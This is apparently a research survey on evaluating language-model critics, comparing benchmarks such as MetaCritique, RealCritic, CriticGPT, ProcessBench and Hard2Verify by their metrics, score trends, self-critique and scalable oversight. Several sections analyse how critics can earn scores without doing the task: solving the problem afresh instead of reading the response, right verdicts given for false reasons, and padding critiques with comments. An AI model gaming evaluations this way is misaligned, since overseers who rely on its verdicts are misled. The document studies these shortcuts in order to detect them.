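A single score also doesn't show what is wrong with a critique. When annotators sorted the faults in the critiques, the most common were overlooked errors and missing or poor suggestions for revision. They also found correct content treated as an error, false statements and repetition. A critique that scores 5 could have any of these faults, and they matter differently to someone who has to act on it.

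### Counting single claims

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, separate false statements from omissions. Their method, MetaCritique, works in three steps. GPT-4 first writes a reference answer and a reference critique. It then splits both the reference critique and the critic's text into the smallest claims that make sense by themselves. Finally, it makes two kinds of true-or-false decision:

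- For each claim in the critic's text, is it factually right? The share that are right is the *precision*.
- For each claim in the reference critique, does the critic's text state or imply it? The share that it covers is the *recall*.

The overall score is the F1 of the two, with recall in place of the catch rate.

Suppose the critic that blamed the division makes four claims: there are eight razors, the coupon is worth 2 dollars, 6 ÷ 8 is 0.65, and the answer is incorrect. Three are true, so precision is 0.75. Suppose the reference also makes four claims: the second pack is free, the bill should be 2 dollars, each razor costs 25 cents, and the answer is incorrect. The critic covers only the last, so recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.375, whereas verdict scoring would have given it full marks for calling the answer incorrect.

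However, counting claims can undervalue a short critique that finds the error. A critique consisting only of "The second pack is free" would have a precision of 1 and, on a strict reading, a recall of 0.25. Its F1 would be 0.4, barely better than the bad critique's, although it identifies the generator's only mistake. A grader that also credited what follows from the remark would give it a higher score. The problem arises because every claim has the same weight, which also lets a critic raise its precision by adding obvious truths such as the number of razors.

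Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on 100 questions with flawed answers, each with one critique by a person and two by models. The human critiques averaged 3.3 claims and the model critiques 8.1. Two postgraduates labelled every claim and a third resolved their disagreements. GPT-4 matched these labels on 88 to 89 percent of the precision decisions and 85 to 87 percent of the recall decisions. Another postgraduate matched them about as often on a sample of 100 claims. Without a reference answer written in advance, GPT-4 matched 81 to 86 percent of the precision labels.

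These results support the individual decisions more than the scores built from them. The people worked with claims GPT-4 had extracted and reference critiques it had written, so an error GPT-4 missed would be missing from the human scores too. A critic that found it would get credit for a true claim but none for covering the error. Two annotators rated the reference critiques 6.6 out of 7 on average, which suggests that such gaps were uncommon on these questions. Sun and colleagues left out tasks, including coding, where finding the errors requires special tools. A grader's references would be least reliable on those tasks.

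### Judging a critique by the correction

In January 2025, Tang and colleagues proposed a way to avoid grading the text at all. A good critique should lead to a better answer, so they have the critic write a corrected response and check whether its final answer is right. Let x be a query and s the response to it. The critic writes a critique k and then a correction y, and the score is

score = E[I(y)], where (k, y) ~ P(x, s, instructions)

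P is the critic's distribution over outputs, I(y) is 1 if the correction ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all queries. The benchmark has three settings, which differ in where s comes from and how often the critic tries:

- In *self-critique*, the critic itself wrote s.
- In *cross-critique*, other models wrote s. About half of these responses are correct.
- In *iterative critique*, the critic goes through several rounds and sees all its earlier critiques and corrections.

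The 2,093 items come from five mathematics datasets and three multiple-choice ones. Tang and colleagues kept the strongest model's response when several models got a question wrong, because its reasoning gave the critic more to examine. They kept the weakest model's response when several got the question right, because it was more likely to contain muddled steps.

Scoring the correction works better than using outcome labels when a response reaches the right answer through a faulty step. A critic that objects to the step and then reaches the same answer by a sound route gets full credit, whereas outcome labels would count the objection as a false alarm. Scoring the correction is less fair to a critic that explains an error perfectly but then makes an arithmetic slip, because that critic gets no credit.

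#### Solving the problem afresh

The critique k does not appear in I(y), so a strong model can ignore the response, solve the problem itself and score well whatever its critique says. To discourage this, Tang and colleagues prompt the critic to go through the response step by step, stop at the first error, copy the steps before it and continue from there. They also wrote a check that uses another model to detect critics that solve the problem first or evade the errors they have named. Human reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled critiques followed the required format, so the team left the check out of the scoring.

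That result shows that critics wrote things in the right order, which is weaker than showing that the critique produced the correction. A model that already knows the answer can write a plausible critique to lead up to it. The published scores allow a more useful comparison, between each model's corrections and its accuracy when it simply solves the same queries:

| Critic | Solves the queries directly | Self-critique | Cross-critique |
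|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Tang and colleagues compare cross-critique with a baseline of 50 percent, which a critic would get by returning every response unchanged. All six models beat it, but four would have scored at least as well by ignoring the response and solving the problem directly, although the difference for LLaMA is only 0.2 points. A critic's score is evidence that reading the response helped only if it beats both the 50 percent baseline and the critic's direct accuracy, which is the harder of the two.

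Only o1-mini gained from self-critique, and its average gain of 3.3 points should be interpreted with caution because it came from large gains on College Math and ARC, a set of science questions. Over the other six datasets, its average change was −2.9 points. The model's direct scores on College Math and ARC were suspiciously low. On ARC it got 68.1 percent, while every other model got at least 86. Something like the format of its answers may have lowered these direct scores.

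In the iterative setting, three of the six models did worse with each round. In each new round, the critic is asked whether it is sure and told not to copy its earlier critique, which could lead it to abandon a correct judgment.

#### Giving the critique to someone else

A cleaner test has a different model make the correction. Lan and colleagues had two models revise the same responses using critiques from different sources. InternLM2-20B corrected 50.5 percent of the mathematics and code responses with the human-revised reference critiques, 10.3 percent with its own critiques and 7.2 percent with Llama2-70B's. This ranking matches CriticEval's scores. However, GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the reference critiques, so they may have contained part of the solution.

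Lan and colleagues also ran a necessary control, in which models revised their answers without any critique. Averaged over the models they evaluated, 14.4 percent of revisions on mathematics and code were right with no critique, 13.0 percent with the model's own critique and 43.7 percent with the reference critique. The models' own critiques thus slightly reduced accuracy on these tasks, though they helped a little on others, such as translation and chat.

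Li and colleagues hold the reviser constant too. They pass critiques to two models not used in the training, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, and compare how much the revised responses improve. If the reviser and its instructions stay the same, differences in the outcome have to come from the critiques. A builder could also delete any final answer from the critique before the reviser sees it, to stop critics from simply supplying the answer.

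### Bugs caught and false complaints

For most real work there is no final answer to check, and people have to judge the critique. In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues did this for code with two kinds of known bug:

- *Inserted bugs.* Contractors edited programs by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review. They also ran a model critic on the edited program and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.
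- *Natural bugs.* These were errors by ChatGPT that a contractor had already noticed during ordinary rating work.

The inserted bugs were harder to find than the natural ones and usually more severe, but they were unlike the errors that models make. The natural bugs were realistic but easier to find, since somebody had already caught each of them. Neither set therefore measures how well a critic finds natural bugs that people miss, where help would be most valuable.

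CriticGPT, the critic in OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, quotes a piece of the program and comments on it. In one example, a function should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and the program checks whether the path starts with those characters. CriticGPT quotes that line and points out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check.

Contractors saw four critiques of the same program at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the known bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. They also had a description of the known bug, and they agreed with each other more with it than without it. The description gave human graders a reference, as CriticEval's reference critiques do for a model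 grader.

Graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' critiques in 63 percent of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80 percent on inserted ones. The reviewers were experienced contractors who had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar libraries and difficult bugs. They don't claim that the reviewers were the best available.

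#### Why longer critiques do better and worse

Longer critiques tend to catch more bugs but also contain more false complaints. Suppose each comment independently has a 25 percent chance of naming the known bug and a 20 percent chance of being spurious. A critique with two comments then has a 44 percent chance of catching the bug and a 36 percent chance of containing at least one spurious complaint. With five comments, the chances rise to 76 and 67 percent. A benchmark that counted only bugs caught would rank the critic that writes five comments far higher, even though each of its comments is no more likely to be right.

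McAleese and colleagues turned this into a setting that they could adjust. Their search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques of a program and picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

The reward score comes from a model trained to predict the contractors' ratings. A larger bonus makes the procedure select longer critiques. Across four values of the bonus, critiques averaged two to five quoted passages, and plotting the results gives a curve of completeness against spurious claims. Comparing whole curves is fairer than comparing single points because it shows whether one critic finds more problems at the same rate of spurious claims. People who edited CriticGPT's comments achieved a better tradeoff than any point on CriticGPT's curve, mostly by deleting some of the comments.

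Nobody knows which point on the curve is best. McAleese and colleagues write that finding out would require training a model on the ratings produced at each setting, which was too expensive. The best point also depends on how the critiques are used, because a reviewer can discard a bad comment in seconds if it is easy to check but may need an hour if it is obscure.

Another experiment used answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24 percent of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of answers rated flawless. Persuasion may explain part of the difference, since the contractors who saw critiques had just read an argument for a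 lower rating.

### Comparing a critic's reasons with people's

Research in 2026 has used comparisons with human critiques to grade a model's reasons separately from its verdict. Most of this work studies models that choose the better of two responses, and uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their choices.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points and kept the items with three to seven points. The model under test chooses a response and lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five. Another model pairs these reasons with the human points and scores each pair from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a vague remark can't earn credit more than once. *Rationale consistency* is the total of the matched scores divided by the number of human points, averaged over the items.

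In one item, a user asks for advertisements for Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second of two sets and made four points. The first set never mentioned Tips, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and o3-mini also preferred the second set. o3 counted the characters, noticed the missing name and matched three of the expert's points. o3-mini matched none, and instead praised the second set's emojis and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

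Over the whole set, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The best of 19 models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because a model that gives five reasons can match at most five of the seven points on the longest lists, or 0.71, and two people may prefer the same response for different reasons. The measure is a form of recall, so a false reason can lower the score only by taking the place of one that would have matched.

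The most worrying result is that training a model on verdicts alone can make its verdicts a worse proxy for the quality of its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct choices, its consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. When the reward also required matching reasons, consistency rose to 0.37, and the models trained this way chose more accurately on two other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) calls a right choice with flawed reasoning "spurious correctness" and reports that models got worse when trained on the judgments of critics with a high rate of it.

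#### Missing points and misstated ones

In October 2026, Li and colleagues distinguished between leaving a point out and getting it wrong. A model trained on human critiques lists the key points that a good critique should cover, and a second component marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of each, precision is m ÷ (m + e), recall is m ÷ (m + u + e), and their F1 simplifies to

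2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

A misstated point adds twice as much to the denominator as a missing one. With three points matched, one missing and one misstated, the score is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. Precision here covers only the listed points, so a critic could invent a complaint that isn't on the list without lowering its score. MetaCritique, by contrast, checks every claim the critic makes.

Li and colleagues use this score as a training reward. To evaluate the result, they report the share of correct choices that come with an unreliable critique, which they define as one whose agreement with the core argument of the human critique is at most 0.5. The share was 17 percent for a model based on Gemma3-12B, and 26 percent when they removed the reward for key points. GPT-5.5 compared the critiques, so these figures have the same weakness as any method that uses a model as grader.

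Human critiques are expensive, and *Judging the Justification* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need them. It checks whether each explanation is valid and supports the verdict. This would catch the false claim about 6 ÷ 8. But without a list of what the critic should have found, the method can pass an explanation that leaves out the most serious error.

### What each method can detect

| Method | Can detect | Cannot detect |
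|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, as in Google CriticBench by Luo and colleagues | A wrong verdict | A right verdict for a false reason |
| First wrong step, as in ProcessBench | A complaint about the wrong step | A false explanation of the right step |
| One score against a reference, as in CriticEval by Lan and colleagues | A critique that is worse overall than the reference | Which fault lowered the score |
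| Single claims, as in MetaCritique by Sun and colleagues | False claims, and reference points left out | Whether a claim matters, or errors that the reference also missed |
| The critic's own correction, as in RealCritic by Tang and colleagues | A correction that ends in a wrong answer | Whether the critique contributed to the correction |
| Human ratings with known bugs, by McAleese and colleagues | A known bug missed, and invented bugs that the raters recognise | Missed bugs that nobody has recorded |
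| Matching human reasons, by Wang and colleagues | A right choice without the reasons people gave | False reasons beside the matching ones |
| Key points, as in EnGRICH by Li and colleagues | Key points left out or misstated | False complaints about anything else |
| Validity without a reference, as in *Judging the Justification* | Invalid reasons, and reasons that don't support the verdict | A serious error that the critique never mentions |

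## What a score shows about critic ability

The best critics of 2026 judge olympiad proofs well above chance, while most models in the first critique benchmarks judged grade-school sums at about chance. Critics may have become better at noticing errors in a response, or at solving the problem themselves and checking only whether the two answers agree. Comparing answers earns a good score on many benchmarks, but it doesn't work for proofs or essays, which have no short answer to compare.

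### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Luo and colleagues tested pretrained models from the PaLM 2, LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families on Google CriticBench. Only PaLM-2-L clearly beat guessing on mathematics and question answering, and its score of 54.14 percent on code may be no better than chance. Because only one model stood above the rest, the results can't show whether critique ability appears suddenly in large models, as Luo and colleagues suggest, or grows steadily with size.

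By February 2024, GPT-4 was far ahead of the other general models on the Tsinghua CriticBench, with an F1 of 86.0. The next jump came from models trained to reason at length before they answer. In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported ProcessBench scores of 87.9 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and 61.9 for GPT-4o, which lacks this training. The gap between the two was 14 points on grade-school problems and 36 on OlympiadBench. Newer models also scored higher at the same size. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 scored 29.1, 52.7 and 58.0.

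In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether programs met their written descriptions. When asked for a direct yes or no, the models accepted about 52 to 78 percent of the HumanEval programs. Every one of these programs was a reference solution, so yes always counted as the right answer, and a critic that always said yes would have scored 100 percent. GPT-4o rejected nearly half of the programs, but the results don't show how many bugs it would have caught. A few of the rejections may have been justified, since some of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong.

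GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 52.4 to 11.0 percent when it also had to give an explanation and a corrected program. Jin and Chen interpret this as harm from step-by-step prompting. However, the model had to give its verdict before the explanation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning before a verdict. With another of their prompts, the model had to describe what the program should do and then what it does before comparing the two. GPT-4o's pass rate with that prompt was 85.4 percent.

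In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics on Hard2Verify. In judging whole solutions, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7 percent, and GPT-4.1, released a few months before GPT-5, had 58.9 percent. GPT-5's published scores imply that it accepted 36 of the 42 correct solutions and rejected 148 of the 158 faulty ones. In the same step-by-step verdicts, GPT-5 correctly located the first error in 107 of the faulty solutions, so in 41 of its 148 correct rejections it disagreed with the annotators about where the solution first went wrong.

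The amount of reasoning also affected scores. When judging single steps, the open model gpt-oss-120B had a harmonic mean of 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Voting over up to 16 quick judgments barely improved the score of the smaller gpt-oss-20B. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so spending more time on each step helps more than making many quick judgments.

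In April 2026, Naik and colleagues found that average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models scored lower than frontier models mostly because they missed more errors. Their miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while their false-alarm rate was only 1.1 points higher. Two months later, Zhao and colleagues reported that Gemini-3-Flash had the top score on reasoning about sound, 67.9, compared with 37.2 for random verdicts.

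| Date | Task and source | Measure | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Code in Google CriticBench, Luo and colleagues | Accuracy | PaLM-2-L 54.1 | Other pretrained models near 50 |
| December 2024 | First wrong step in mathematics, Zheng and colleagues | Harmonic mean | o1-mini 87.9 | GPT-4o 61.9 |
| 2025 | Correct HumanEval programs, Jin and Chen | Pass rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.0 | GPT-4o 52.4 |
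| October 2025 | Whole olympiad solutions, Pandit and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | GPT-5 89.7 | GPT-4.1 58.9 |
| April 2026 | Olympiad proofs, Naik and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.7 | Qwen3.5-35B 76.6 |
| June 2026 | Reasoning about sound, Zhao and colleagues | Their overall score | Gemini-3-Flash 67.9 | Step-Audio-R1, best open model, 63.2 |

The tasks, measures and labels differ between rows, so the rows don't show how critic ability grows, and comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons across rows.

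### Old scores and full scales

The two 2026 studies in the table do not report their models' scores on Google CriticBench, the Tsinghua CriticBench or ProcessBench. Outsiders would need the Google CriticBench items to score a new model on it, and Lan and colleagues listed those items as unreleased in 2024. The 54 percent figure on code was measured on models from 2023, so treating it as a limit on current models would be a guess.

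Other scores may have little room left to rise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark *saturated* when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They call it *stagnation* when the top scores bunch together at a lower level, because a new kind of model may spread them out again. By their measure, nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks were saturated. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

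The index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the standard error of that gap. It approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. In December 2024, ProcessBench had an overall index of almost 0, because 30 points separated the first model from the fifth. Its GSM8K part had an index of about 0.09, which still counts as low. But o1-mini already scored 93.2 on that part, and wrong labels may account for some of the remaining seven points.

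For whole solutions in Hard2Verify, the top five critics score within six points of each other and the index is 0.81, which counts as high. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items in the formula to keep very large benchmarks from dominating, so Hard2Verify's 200 solutions count as about 14. If all 200 counted, the index would be 0.05. They acknowledge that the index is sensitive to this choice and report that only 18 percent of their benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, when they used the full number of items.

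The measured gap between GPT-5 and the fifth critic, gpt-oss-20B, is six points. This is within the 95 percent margin of error, which is about eight points if their results are independent, because only 42 of the solutions are correct. Including more correct solutions would help distinguish these critics, and so would scoring how well they locate errors, where GPT-5 was still far from the maximum score.

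### Solving the problem instead of reading the response

A critic could ignore a response's reasoning, solve the query itself, and return "correct" if its answer matches the response's final answer. Such a critic might, for example, solve 60 percent of the queries and, on another 20 percent, reach the same wrong answer as the benchmark's incorrect response.

| The critic's own answer | How often | Verdict on a correct response | Verdict on an incorrect response |
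|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | "Correct", which is right | "Incorrect", which is right |
| The same wrong answer as the response | 20% | "Incorrect", a false alarm | "Correct", a missed error |
| Some other wrong answer | 20% | "Incorrect", a false alarm | "Incorrect", which is right |

This critic is right on 60 percent of the correct responses and 80 percent of the incorrect ones, so it scores 70 percent on a balanced set. In general, if *s* is the share of queries it solves and *w* the share on which it repeats the given wrong answer, then

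accuracy = (1 + s − w) ÷ 2

A model that solved 95 percent of the queries and repeated the wrong answer on 2 percent would score 96.5 percent. Critics' scores could therefore rise year after year as models get better at solving problems, even if no critic learned to read a response.

The choice of items affects how well this shortcut works. Google CriticBench contains each generator's most common wrong answers, on queries where that generator gives the right answer about as often as the wrong one. For a critic that resembles the generator, *s* and *w* are then nearly equal, and the formula gives about 50 percent. A stronger critic, with *s* well above *w*, would still score above 50 percent by using the shortcut.

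#### Evidence that fits both explanations

Luo and colleagues found that critics judge responses more accurately when the model is more certain of its answer to the query. A critic that compares the response's answer with its own would show this pattern because it solves more of those queries. A critic that reads the reasoning would show it too, because the reasoning is probably easier to follow on queries that models answer confidently.

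The explanations make different predictions for queries on which a model is confidently wrong. If a model gives the right answer 5 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 90 percent of the time, a critic that compares answers would judge the model's own responses correctly only 7.5 percent of the time. A critic that reads the responses should do better. Luo and colleagues plot accuracy against certainty and against the correctness rate in separate graphs, so the confidently wrong cases are hard to pick out.

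Lin and colleagues found that models that answer questions better also criticise better, and that the two abilities improve at nearly the same rate. The link between answering and correcting is weaker. They also found many questions on which a model judged the response correctly but neither answered the question correctly nor corrected the response. These cases could be evidence that the model read the response, but they also arise in the situation in the last row of the table above, where a critic with a different wrong answer correctly rejects the response.

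#### Similar solvers, different critics

Models that solve problems about equally well can get very different scores as critics, which we wouldn't expect if critics only compared a response's answer with their own. In the Tsinghua CriticBench, Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, answered 45 percent of the questions correctly and Vicuna-33b answered 42 percent, but their F1 scores as critics were 25.8 and 51.8. Lin and colleagues suggest that Phi-2's training, which relied on textbook-style data, neglected critique. Phi-2 may also have scored low because it rarely called responses wrong, since F1 rewards frequent flagging.

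Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version of Qwen2.5-72B with special training in mathematics, solved slightly more problems than the general model in RealCritic, Tang and colleagues' benchmark of corrections. But it scored lower on ProcessBench, 45.5 against 61.2. The smaller Qwen math model also scored lower there than its general counterpart, 19.9 against 32.6. Something other than solving ability must explain these gaps, but it could just as well be the ability to follow an unfamiliar prompt as the ability to find errors.

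A similar result for sound depends on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answers questions relatively well but scores only 42.1 as a critic, while Gemma-4-E4B answers less well but scores 50.5. Those critic scores come from a prompt with worked examples. Without the examples, Gemma-4-E4B scores 38.1, below Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's 41.1.

#### Right answers as a control

ProcessBench is a firmer test of critic ability, because a critic that compared only final answers would accept the 259 faulty Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer. Even if it identified the first wrong step in each of the other 500, it would catch only 65.9 percent of the faulty solutions. If it also accepted every correct solution, the harmonic mean of the two rates would be 79.4.

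o1-mini scored 82.4. To reach that score, it must have located the error in at least 532 solutions, including at least 32 with the right final answer. On OlympiadBench the limit for comparing answers is 86.1, and o1-mini scored 87.2. So o1-mini did more than compare final answers. The other models in Zheng and colleagues' study fell below both limits, but that doesn't show that they compared answers, since the limits assume a critic that solves every problem.

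#### Proofs without a final answer

About four fifths of Hard2Verify's items are open-ended. Pandit and colleagues chose such problems so that a critic couldn't judge solutions by comparing short answers. GPT-5 still rejected 94 percent of the faulty solutions, which is good evidence that it found fault with the arguments themselves.

On Hard2Verify the weak critics accepted nearly everything, whereas a poor solver that compared answers would disagree with most responses and reject them. Judging by its scores for naming the first wrong step, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions but found the first error in only 2 of the 158 faulty ones. The critics that missed the most errors were roughly the weakest at mathematics, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic needs some minimum solving ability before it can verify. On this view, solving ability helps a critic recognise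 that a step doesn't follow, even when there is no answer to compare.

A model's ability to solve problems can also make it a worse critic. Naik and colleagues describe two ways GPT-OSS-120B accepted faulty proofs. Sometimes it repeated the invalid reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it invented a missing part of the argument and passed the proof as if that part had been there. One of their remedies has the model repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

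In 137 of 140 faulty proofs, the model identified the right error with at least one of twelve such prompts. GPT-5 Mini had written the descriptions of those errors, and the researchers inspected only 15 of them. With some of the prompts, the model also rejected many correct proofs, up to 37.3 percent. The result suggests that the model can find most of these errors when a prompt directs it to the right kind of check, but a critic that rejected a proof whenever any of the twelve prompts led to a rejection would reject far too many correct proofs.

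#### Two cheap controls

On any benchmark with final answers, a builder can test whether a critic judges responses by comparing their answers with its own. One control is to have the critic solve each query separately, then look only at correct responses to queries that it got wrong. A critic that compares answers would reject all of these. If the critic accepts many of them, it must be getting information from the response. The critic should solve each query several times, because a model that fails once may succeed when it writes its critique.

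The other control is to show the critic only the query and the final answer, without the reasoning. If its accuracy stays the same, its score is no evidence that it can read a response. If its accuracy falls, the drop shows how much the reasoning contributed. Some of that contribution could come from style, so the builder should still balance the labels for each generator.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

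Solving and judging are hard to compare directly, because one produces answers and the other produces verdicts. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues put them on a common scale by using judgments to choose among answers. They defined three measures:

- **G** is the average quality of a single answer from the generator.
- **D** is the quality of the answer that a *discriminator*, a model that predicts whether an answer has flaws, picks as the best of N.
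- **C** is the quality of the best of N answers when the choice depends on how severe a flaw the model's critique identifies.

If D is higher than G, the model can recognise good answers that it doesn't reliably write. If D is higher than C, it can detect flaws that it doesn't explain. For example, if single answers are right 60 percent of the time (G), the discriminator's picks 75 percent (D) and the picks based on critiques 68 percent (C), then critiques add 8 percentage points over single answers, about half of the 15 points that discriminating adds.

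On some simple tasks, such as addition and putting words in alphabetical order, Saunders and colleagues found C higher than D. But a human checked whether each critique was valid before it counted towards C, while D had no human check, so the result doesn't show that the models explained more flaws than they could detect. To make the comparison fairer, they propose replacing the human with a model that predicts how helpful a critique is. An answer then counts as poor if its critique gets a high helpfulness score. They expect the two versions of C to converge in very large models, which should learn to predict the human ratings easily.

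D can also exceed G if the discriminator solves the problem itself and picks a matching answer, much as a majority vote can raise accuracy without any critique. To show critic ability, D should therefore beat a majority vote over the same N answers. Luo and colleagues came close to this comparison on GSM8K when they removed answers that failed self-critique before taking a vote. This improved on the plain vote by at most 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that self-critique adds some information. However, each critique may also include a new attempt at the problem, which would act as an extra vote.

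For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, Pandit and colleagues compared solving accuracy, the share of steps the model wrote correctly, with judging accuracy, the share of all its steps that it correctly labeled as right or wrong. Judging accuracy was higher on most problems, which they read as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a model that called every step correct would be right about exactly the steps it wrote correctly, so its judging accuracy would equal its solving accuracy. Higher judging accuracy shows that the model found some of its errors, but not that finding errors is easier than avoiding them.

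### Judging one's own work

Luo and colleagues (2023) found that self-critique improved with model size on GSM8K but was poor at every size on code and TruthfulQA. The GSM8K result is more impressive than it looks because the query selection favours questions the generator tends to get wrong. A model that solved each question once more and compared answers would therefore score about 50 percent or less on its own responses. The larger models probably gained something from rereading their solutions.

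In the Tsinghua CriticBench paper, Lin and colleagues found that some weaker models judged a stronger model's responses about as well as the stronger model judged its own, or better. UltraCM, a specially trained critic with 13 billion parameters, came close to GPT-4's own level when it judged GPT-4's responses. These results support using a second model as critic, even a less capable one, if it doesn't share the generator's mistakes. The abstract is easy to misread because it says that weaker models can surpass stronger ones "in their self-critique", but the paper did not find that weak models are especially good at judging their own work.

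Zhao and colleagues measured self-critique as the gap between a model's score when critiquing its own responses and its score when critiquing those of other generators. Of the six models that served as both generator and critic, four did worse on their own responses. The two strongest models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, had the largest deficits. They call this "self-blindness" and suggest that a model critiquing its own response relies on the same assumptions that led to its errors.

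A critic may catch fewer errors in its own responses than in another model's because its own responses are harder to critique. Strong generators make fewer obvious errors, so their responses may be harder for every critic. Suppose critic A catches 50 percent of the errors in its own responses and 60 percent in B's, while critic B catches 55 percent in A's and 65 percent in its own. Both critics do ten points worse on A's responses, so those responses are harder and neither critic has a special problem with its own work. A gap shows that a critic is blind to its own errors only if it is larger than the gap other critics show on the same two groups of responses.

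On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. Pandit and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on the errors in Gemini's solutions, so at least part of the difficulty comes from the solutions themselves. Gemini's acceptance rates for correct steps are better evidence of a bias toward its own work. It accepted 92.9 percent of its own correct steps and 85.1 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate for correct steps depended less on which model wrote them.

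### Other generators, tools and work that people cannot check

A critic's benchmark score depends on which models wrote the responses it judged. Both CriticBench teams found that critics catch the errors of weaker models more easily. In Hard2Verify, three models solved the same set of olympiad problems, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude, the weakest generator. Newer models' errors are likely to be harder to catch, so a critic's catch rate on an old model's responses is probably too high for a new one.

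It is hard to say how much too optimistic the score is. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify used stronger generators, but its problems were also harder, most of the responses were proofs, and the annotators required a justification for every step. The drop reflects the combined effect of all these differences.

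Generators also differ in the kinds of error they make, and a critic may be good at finding only some kinds. In AudioProcessBench, Gemma-4-E4B scored 73.5 on errors in matching a sound to a speaker or answer option, but 42.9 on errors about qualities such as pitch or tone of voice. Its overall score would change with a different mix of errors, even if its skill at each kind stayed the same. A developer with a new generator can label a small sample of its responses and compare the kinds of error with those in the benchmark.

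Better error detection doesn't always lead to better results in use. Zhao and colleagues also used critics' step verdicts to choose one answer from several responses to the same question. Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts led to the right answer 59.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for random verdicts. But Qwen2-Audio-7B, which scored below random at judging steps, reached 50.3 percent. One possible reason is that the method adds up every step's score, so a critic that approves almost everything will favour long responses, which may come from the better generators.

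#### Critics with tools

Luo and colleagues expected a code interpreter to greatly improve critics' results on HumanEval, but they didn't test this. The prediction is plausible because a critic that can run a program only has to find an input on which the program fails, rather than trace the execution itself. Scores for critics without tools may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same models review code in practice.

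A critic with tools still needs to know what to look for. OpenAI's agents could run the tests in SWE-Bench Pro but still reported fewer weak tests than the engineers did. Running a program shows what it does on the inputs the critic chose, and a critic that overlooks a requirement in the description won't test for it.

The better prompts in Jin and Chen's study have the model list the required behaviour and compare it with the code, which imitates testing without running anything. These prompts reduced false alarms for GPT-4o, but the test contained no faulty programs, so a critic that had merely become more willing to accept code would have improved in the same way. Trying such a prompt on programs with known bugs before adopting it would show whether the critic still catches them.

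#### Beyond the reach of the labels

People most need critics for work they can't check themselves, but they can't label that work reliably either. Benchmarks can therefore only show how critics' scores change as problems get closer to that point. On ProcessBench, o1-mini's score fell from 93.2 on grade-school problems to 82.4 on Omni-MATH, and QwQ-32B-Preview's fell from 88.0 to 61.3. If such declines continue, a critic that does well on everything people can label could still do badly on problems just beyond that. The measured decline is probably smaller than the true one, because Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions from ProcessBench when their experts could not agree on them.

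The gap between discriminating and critiquing also matters here. If a model can tell that an answer is wrong but doesn't explain why, a supervisor who can't check the answer has to trust the model's verdict.

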